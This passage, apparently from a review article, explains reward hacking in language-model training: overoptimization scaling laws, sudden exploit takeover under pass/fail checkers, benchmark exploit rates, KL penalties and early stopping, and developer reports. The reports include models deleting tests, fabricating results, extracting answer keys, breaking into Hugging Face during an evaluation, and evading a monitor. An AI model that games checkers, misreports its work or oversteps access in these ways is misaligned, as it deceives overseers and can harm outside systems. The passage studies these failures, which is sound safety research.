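Applying such curves to training assumes that one number can describe a checker's general capability, but Qwen3-30B-A3B judged programs well and medical answers poorly. It also assumes that results from models that hadn't trained against the overseer hold for models that have. During training, the same checker scores a policy thousands of times and training reinforces whatever scores well, which is how an eight-billion-parameter model came to fool a much larger judge. An overseer that wins half of its games against a new opponent might win hardly any after the opponent has trained against it.

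Extrapolation can also overestimate the checker. Zhou and colleagues found that, on problems of medium difficulty, graders' accuracy rose steadily with their own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When a strong model had written the solutions, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a grader than a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who extrapolated from the medium problems would wrongly expect a larger checker to keep pace with the policy on hard ones, where the policy is least likely to earn reward by solving the problem as intended.

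## How the amount of optimization changes the outcome

A policy that shows no sign of an exploit after 20 training steps may use it in most responses by step 300. Optimization pressure is how far a procedure has pushed a policy towards higher measured reward, and researchers measure it in three main ways.

Optimization is easiest to measure in training steps, but the amount per step can vary widely. Lyu and colleagues drew 256 responses per step, while the runs on leaky MBPP tests drew about 16. The learning rate also affects how far each step moves the policy.

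The second measure of optimization is the number of samples, which applies even without training. In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest, so a larger n means more optimization.

The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all possible responses y

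The KL divergence between two policies is measured in nats and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a policy starts with an exploit in 1 per cent of its responses, and optimization changes only that share.

| Exploit's share of responses | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.61 |
| 100% | 4.61 |

For best-of-n selection, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

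### The overoptimization laws

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human ratings were too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

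True reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gain over the starting policy:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit erodes. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The table shows the calculation for α = 1 and β = 0.4.

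| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1.25 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| Gain at the peak | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Gain at twice the peak distance | 0 | 1.10 |

In this example, best-of-n does best with about 12 samples and has lost all its gain by about 1,400. Because α and β differ between methods, the columns show the shapes of the curves but not which method is better. For any values of α and β, reinforcement learning keeps 61 per cent of its maximum gain at twice the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run twice as long as the ideal would therefore lose about two-fifths of that maximum gain.

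The peak for reinforcement learning is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. Reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 nats to 106. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the small reward models got larger, so policies could be optimized further against a larger reward model before reaching the peak. Policy size made little difference, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

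Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why true reward falls behind measured reward. If measured reward is true reward plus independent noise, optimization partly selects for the noise. When true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any measured gain is real, so true reward rises more slowly than measured reward but never falls. For true reward to fall, there must be another problem, such as responses unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, answers may become so long that length no longer indicates quality.

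The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. The researchers warned that both trends could stop holding once policies became capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for the amount of preference data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL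 budget. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The predicted dependence on data fitted well for reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but they tested it with best-of-n selection and by reweighting fixed samples, not by training a policy.

### Why a binary checker can fail suddenly

A reward model gives graded scores, so a policy can exploit it gradually, for instance by making each answer slightly longer. A pass-or-fail checker gives no reward for an exploit that almost works, and even one that works spreads slowly at first because the policy rarely samples it.

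Under the policy-gradient equation from the two-option model, a rare exploit spreads slowly at first. In this example, the exploit always passes and honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. If the exploit starts at 1 per cent of rollouts, its share stays below 10 per cent for 88 per cent of the time it takes to reach half. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the figure is 99 per cent. Growing from 1 to 5 per cent of rollouts raises the average reward by only about 0.03, which ordinary variation between steps can easily hide. A developer would see a long flat period and then a sudden rise, although the equation contains no threshold.

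KL also gives little warning. In the first table, it is only 0.14 nats when the exploit reaches 10 per cent, and the exploit can take over completely with no more KL than choosing the best of about 270 samples would produce. Gao and colleagues made the general point that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

The flat period is short or absent if the exploit is common from the start. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the checker that allowed approximate answers was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

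### When measured and true reward separate

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, mentioned earlier, compared two checkers, and their results diverged in the middle of training. Each problem described several trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The exploit was to list the eastbound trains instead. The stricter checker blocked this by renaming every train and car before testing the answer.

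The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one against each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. For the copy trained against the flawed checker, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the measured reward kept rising while the true reward levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained against the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The researchers did only one run per checker, so the rewards might separate much earlier or later in another run.

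Gupta and Joshi report timings from other experiments.

| Source of reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fixed copy of a model scoring its confidence in the policy's answers | Exploited near step 100 |
| Test file the policy could rewrite, after fine-tuning on some exploits | Two of six models began exploiting within 100 steps |
| Language model giving yes-or-no verdicts | Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps |
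| Judge fine-tuned to grade mathematics | Measured reward left true reward near step 450 |
| Several rewards based only on the policy's own outputs | Even the most stable settings collapsed by about step 1,000 |

These step counts aren't directly comparable because the runs differ in batch size, learning rate and exposure, which also affected onset in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Five of the ten runs with the yes-or-no judge collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Tests that stop after 150 steps or use a single seed can therefore miss an exploit that would take over later or in another run.

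*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* also compared two released models whose training differed mainly in length. OLMo-3 32B never used the exploit of listing the trains in 1,000 tasks, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it in 13. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it comes from only one pair of models. OLMo-3.1 also solved only 81 per cent of the easiest tasks, compared with 99 per cent for OLMo-3, so the extra training changed more than its use of this exploit.

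More computation when answering had a similar effect. GPT-5 mini used the exploit in no tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Its parameters were the same each time, so low-effort tests can underestimate what a trained model has learned to exploit.

### Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests finished models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, with a command line, Python and a set of files. It has four families of tasks, each with six steps:

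- cleaning event data, then training and evaluating a simple model
- tracing a fault through service logs and writing a fix
- speeding up a program without changing its results
- rebuilding a dataset from scattered fragments

The benchmark gives an agent either a single step or a chain of up to seven steps. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputes the correct results, and fixed rules flag possible exploits in the activity log, such as reading the grader's leftover files, altering the evaluation, or inventing intermediate results to skip work. When the benchmark's author checked 50 flagged runs by hand, 94 per cent contained real exploits.

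The table gives each model's exploit rates on the standard tasks and on the harder versions described earlier.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
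| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The small rates need caution because DeepSeek-V3's published rates for individual task families don't fit the stated sample sizes. Those rates are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, but the paper describes only ten instances per family. Even if all six steps of every instance counted separately, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7 per cent.

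Exploits also became more common in longer chains, with the sharpest rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself.

### What the DeepSeek comparison shows

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9 per cent and V3's was 0.6 per cent, and the gap was large in all four task families. The two completed similar shares of the tasks (81.2 and 77.8 per cent), so a difference in general ability probably doesn't explain the gap, although some of the successes may have involved exploits.

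The comparison rules out differences in pretraining as the cause. It doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in all their later training. V3 was trained on example answers, unlike R1-Zero, and these may have taught it to follow instructions faithfully, which would explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't show what happens as reinforcement learning increases, because it has only two points. Testing successive checkpoints from one training run, with everything else fixed, would measure that directly.

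Within each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models classed as more focused on reasoning also exploited more on the benchmark. These comparisons are weaker because the models differ in more ways and classifying them involves judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is classed as the more reasoning-focused Anthropic model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came later and exploited less.

### The effect of hardening

The hardening mentioned earlier combined four changes, which the author also tested one at a time.

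| Change to the environment | Average exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Unpredictable file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step was really done | 4.4% |
| Access only to necessary files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict rules for reading answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four changes, task success stayed at about 83 per cent. Since nobody retrained the models, the experiment shows only that hardening blocks the exploits they already use. A policy trained in the hardened environment would have many more chances to find other exploits.

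### KL penalties

A developer can limit optimization by subtracting λ × KL from the reward, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the two-option model, without GRPO's rescaling, this multiplies the exploit's starting odds by exp((a − s)/λ). The table assumes that the exploit always passes and starts at 1 per cent, while honest attempts stay at a 20 per cent success rate. The last column shows the same penalty's effect with a perfect checker and a policy that can improve from 20 per cent.

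| λ | Final share of the exploit | Final success with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 75% |

A KL penalty strong enough to contain the exploit also limits learning of intended solutions. The result is better if training can raise the rate of correct answers as easily as the rate of exploits. Suppose the policy starts with 1 per cent exploits and 19 per cent correct answers. Using only the exploit would give a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the starting policy. Using both in their original proportions would give 1.6 nats and earn the same reward, so the penalty favours the mixture. In practice, training may still increase the exploit faster if it works on every problem.

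In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty affected true reward much as early stopping did. At any given KL divergence, penalized and unpenalized policies earned about the same true reward, but the penalized ones earned a higher measured reward. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Moya and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a penalty can't guarantee fewer exploits without also sacrificing correct answers. The penalty uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts, and neither distinguishes exploits from correct answers. In one of their simulations, exploits still became more common when training penalized steep gradients instead.

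Penalizing a known flaw may not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a correction for excessive length, but this didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Clipping and early stopping

GRPO's clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up. Even if each update could raise a token's probability by at most 20 per cent of its current value, 35 updates could take it from 0.1 to 50 per cent. Clipping can therefore delay an exploit without removing the incentive to use it. El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping with random checker errors, so their results are little evidence about exploits.

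Early stopping prevents later harm if the developer knows when to stop. The policy that Plesner and colleagues trained with the smaller judge got worse after an early peak, so stopping early would have helped it. In the train problems, stopping at step 250 would have kept nearly all of the true reward and avoided most of the exploitation.

The developer needs an independent measure of true reward to find that point. The measured reward was still rising in both runs, and Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone is not enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward and reporting both the best and final checkpoints. They also advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

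Stopping early also gives up any real improvement still to come, and an alternative is to update the checker. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the true reward. With four rounds, the true reward would peak at four times the distance, and the gain at the peak would be four times as large. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

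### Group size

Larger groups make a rare exploit easier to find and strengthen the expected push towards it, as earlier sections described. They also make it more likely that a checker error rewards a wrong response. When all eight responses in a group are wrong, an accurate checker gives the policy nothing to learn from. But if each verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the chance that at least one wrong response is accepted is 57 per cent, rising to 81 per cent in a group of 16. If only one is accepted, it receives a large advantage.

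This may explain a result from Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report. Flipping all the verdicts in up to 15 per cent of groups kept the best score within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When every verdict in a group of eight failures is flipped, the group becomes eight successes and the advantages are still zero.

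Natural errors also tend to occur together. One audit found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on the same prompt in groups of eight, although the prompts' difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, a developer learns about as much about the checker's error rate from eight verdicts on the same prompt as from 1.7 independent ones. Developers therefore learn more by testing the checker on more prompts than by using larger groups.

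### When more training did no further harm

Longer training doesn't always make exploitation worse. The runs on the leaky MBPP tests and most of Wong and colleagues' honest runs on easy problems, both described in earlier sections, stayed stable up to step 800.

Extra training steps can also stop having much effect. This happened with Egashira and colleagues' approximate-answer checker once nearly every response earned the reward. The policy got no worse, but further training with the same checker couldn't recover the missing improvement.

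A long run without an exploit is stronger evidence when it includes many samples. The 800-step runs on leaky tests sampled about 12,800 responses each, so an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses had a 12 per cent chance of turning up in a given run. With 256 responses per step, the chance over 800 steps would have been 87 per cent.

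## What developers and evaluators report from frontier models

Most policies in the experiments described so far are small, and most training runs last a few hundred steps. Frontier developers train much larger models across thousands of environments, so rare exploits have far more chances to appear. Outsiders know little about those runs. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described exploits that spread while OpenAI was training a reasoning model. But the environments were closed source, as Wong and colleagues point out, so other researchers can't repeat the run or measure how common the exploits were at the start.

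Most public evidence comes from evaluations of finished models, which can show that a model exploits a flaw but not that training rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some findings from their own training data, which allow a closer comparison with the small experiments.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's unintended habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4. Much of it came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses were 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so on average they used the word about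 78 times as often as other responses.

One of the rewards OpenAI used during reinforcement learning was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score the outputs with the words higher.

That matches the growth condition, under which training reinforces whatever scores above the average for the same prompt. The case also resembles the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who added a bonus for particular words to a judge's scores, except that OpenAI hadn't planted the bias. A single goblin metaphor may well be a fair example of playful style, but the model used it too often. A reward that scores each response separately can't detect repetition across thousands of conversations, even if every score is reasonable.

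The reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without them. Mentions were still concentrated in prompts with the instructions, because they had been much more common there from the start. The habit nevertheless spread more readily than the exploits that Ward and colleagues studied, which hardly appeared on most prompts with an unfamiliar format, possibly because a model can use a favourite word in almost any answer but can tamper with a test only when the task includes one.

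OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some reinforcement learning outputs for supervised fine-tuning, making the model more likely to repeat any habits they contain. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 bad examples were enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. In OpenAI's case, the model's own training may have produced such examples.

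No evaluation or training metric had revealed the problem. Users complained about the model's manner, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with a Nerdy setting.

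OpenAI hasn't published the size of the bonus, how often the words appeared before training, or the number of training steps. Without these figures, nobody can calculate an exposure or check whether it would have predicted the timing. OpenAI also reports no run that removed only the reward. Its explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes entirely from its own data.

### Exploits in Anthropic's training data

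Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of about 1.5 million training episodes, or attempts at a task, from the final phase of reinforcement learning. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, summarized the episodes. Various Claude models then read about 400 of them in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

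The review found cases of the model editing or deleting tests, inventing the output of work it hadn't done, and trying to satisfy the criteria it thought a grader would use. The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers its reasoning didn't support, mostly in mathematics. In a multiple-choice puzzle about a folded cube, the model guessed B in its private reasoning because that seemed to be the usual answer. It then told the user that the diagonals matched in only one option, a claim it had never checked.

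A checker that reads only the chosen letter gives a lucky guess full reward. With four options, a blind guess succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so training would favour guessing on problems where the model's reasoning succeeds less often. Anthropic doesn't report whether the cube answer earned a reward. In another example, the model changed code when the user had asked only for an explanation, and Anthropic notes that the episode earned no reward. A behaviour can therefore appear in training data without training having reinforced it.

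The training review gives no rates, but Anthropic published some in September 2026. They appear in an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Language models classified training episodes from five Claude models, flagging those in which the model recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

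| Stage of training | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Middle | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Late | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

In 42.1 per cent of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In another 15.5 per cent it guessed what was in the answer key, and in 12.7 per cent it found a loophole in the rules.

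The rates of this behaviour stayed roughly flat in three models and fell in two, whereas they should have risen if training had consistently rewarded it more than honest work. Anthropic concludes that its training doesn't obviously encourage biased reasoning. The share of accepted errors was similarly flat in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where the flaws had little in common.

An exploit can take over in a few environments, however, with little effect on the overall rate. If it rose from 1 to 50 per cent of episodes in one of a hundred equally common environments, the overall rate would rise by about half a percentage point. The figures also include episodes that earned no reward, so they don't give acceptance rates.

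The classifiers may miss cases too. Anthropic ran a different monitor on its most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic separately examined episodes in which Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that it was in a simulation. These made up about 0.025 per cent of the model's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, and occurred mostly in tasks that involved operating mock websites and applications.

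Flaws in some of these tasks made the intended solution impossible. The model tried to complete them anyway by fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts. When honest attempts can't succeed, training should make any exploit that earns a reward more common. Yet the rate of such attempts in tasks of this kind fell from 0.65 per cent early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14 per cent late. Perhaps the checkers seldom rewarded these attempts, or the model learned from other tasks to avoid them, but Anthropic hasn't published the rewards needed to settle the question.

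### Rewarding a model for stopping

Anthropic has also tried rewarding honest behaviour on impossible tasks. It altered some existing environments so that the model couldn't complete the task, then rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. Under the growth condition, this should help because the honest strategy competing with an exploit now earns a reward.

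Anthropic trained a branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, adding more environments that teach appropriate limits, including some of this kind. It then compared the branch with the released model in simulated scenarios, scoring biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score was 5.2 at the branching point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the branch.

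This is unusually direct evidence from a frontier training run because both versions had the same starting point, but the test used only 12 scenarios and a model as grader. Anthropic also changed other rewards for the released version, penalizing unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees also found the model trained without them more usable. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

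### Exploit rates on impossible tasks

Anthropic also tests finished models on coding problems that have no honest solution. Two secondary sources, *Reward Hacking* and All Things How, give the following rates from its 2026 system cards.

| Model | Exploit rate by default | With a prompt against exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

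All these figures are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which is consistent with only 40 attempts per condition. If so, Mythos Preview's lower default rate reflects a difference of three attempts. The prompt's effect on Opus 4.7 would be a difference of 13, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The same two models had very different rates on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. By default, Mythos Preview used an exploit 13.3 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 24.0 per cent of the time. With the prompt, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rose to 31.6 per cent.

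The default rates on the coding problems are well above those on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where the highest was 13.9 per cent. This fits the finding that exploits are more common when honest work is less likely to succeed, although the two evaluations also used different models and tasks. Since one sentence in the prompt can cut the rate by more than two-thirds, a reported rate reflects the test conditions as much as the model's training.

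### How cheating changes a measurement

Exploits also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task disallowed. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

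| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that could have done some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for tasks it may be unable to do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which implies that METR had classified every attempt at them as cheating.

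Figures from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, suggest how large the underestimate can be. Cursor built an agent to examine solutions to SWE-bench Pro, the flawed coding benchmark discussed earlier, and found that in 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. The model's score fell from 87.1 per cent to 73.0 per cent when Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version histories.

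If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have been about 32 per cent. The model could therefore solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Training on such tasks could still favour copying, because a published fix nearly always passes and so earns more reward than solving the task without it, which succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

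Neither evaluation shows how the models learned to cheat. METR notes that the prompts in its agent software and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, but the published summary contains no training data that would show whether similar exploits had earned rewards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Wong and colleagues, the agents were trying to retrieve the benchmark's answer key, and reward hacking has been suggested as one explanation. Any claim that training caused the attack is an inference, because the attack happened during an evaluation.

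Some indirect evidence comes from *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), in which Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. Anthropic later put this model in a simplified simulation of the attack, where the assigned task had no honest solution. It attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, whereas none of eight production models did. Qi and colleagues report that the checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and they call reward hacking "a pretty plausible culprit" for the real incidents.

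The experiment shows that training on exploits can lead a model to carry out such an attack in a simulation. It can't show what happened in OpenAI's training, which used a different model and undisclosed environments. The simulation is also a limited guide to real behaviour, because Mythos 5 never attacked Hugging Face in the simulation but had already broken into a real company's database during one of Anthropic's incidents.

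### Competing explanations and independent checks

OpenAI attributes the goblins to one badly aimed reward and the reuse of the model's outputs. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in its incidents. It suspects that some of its models try to escape their test environments more often than others mainly because they learned reward hacking in flawed environments. It also thinks that too little training on appropriate limits contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. These explanations are compatible, but each calls for a different repair, such as removing a reward, fixing faulty tests or teaching a model when to give up.

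Anthropic's explanation has also changed. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. It then reran the Mythos 5 incident from several points, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

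So far, outsiders have had limited means of checking these reports. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. METR could then test Anthropic's account of the incidents, but it would also need access to the rewards to establish which behaviours training had reinforced.

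METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would be more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think testing a model before release can distinguish real improvement from better concealment. Telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
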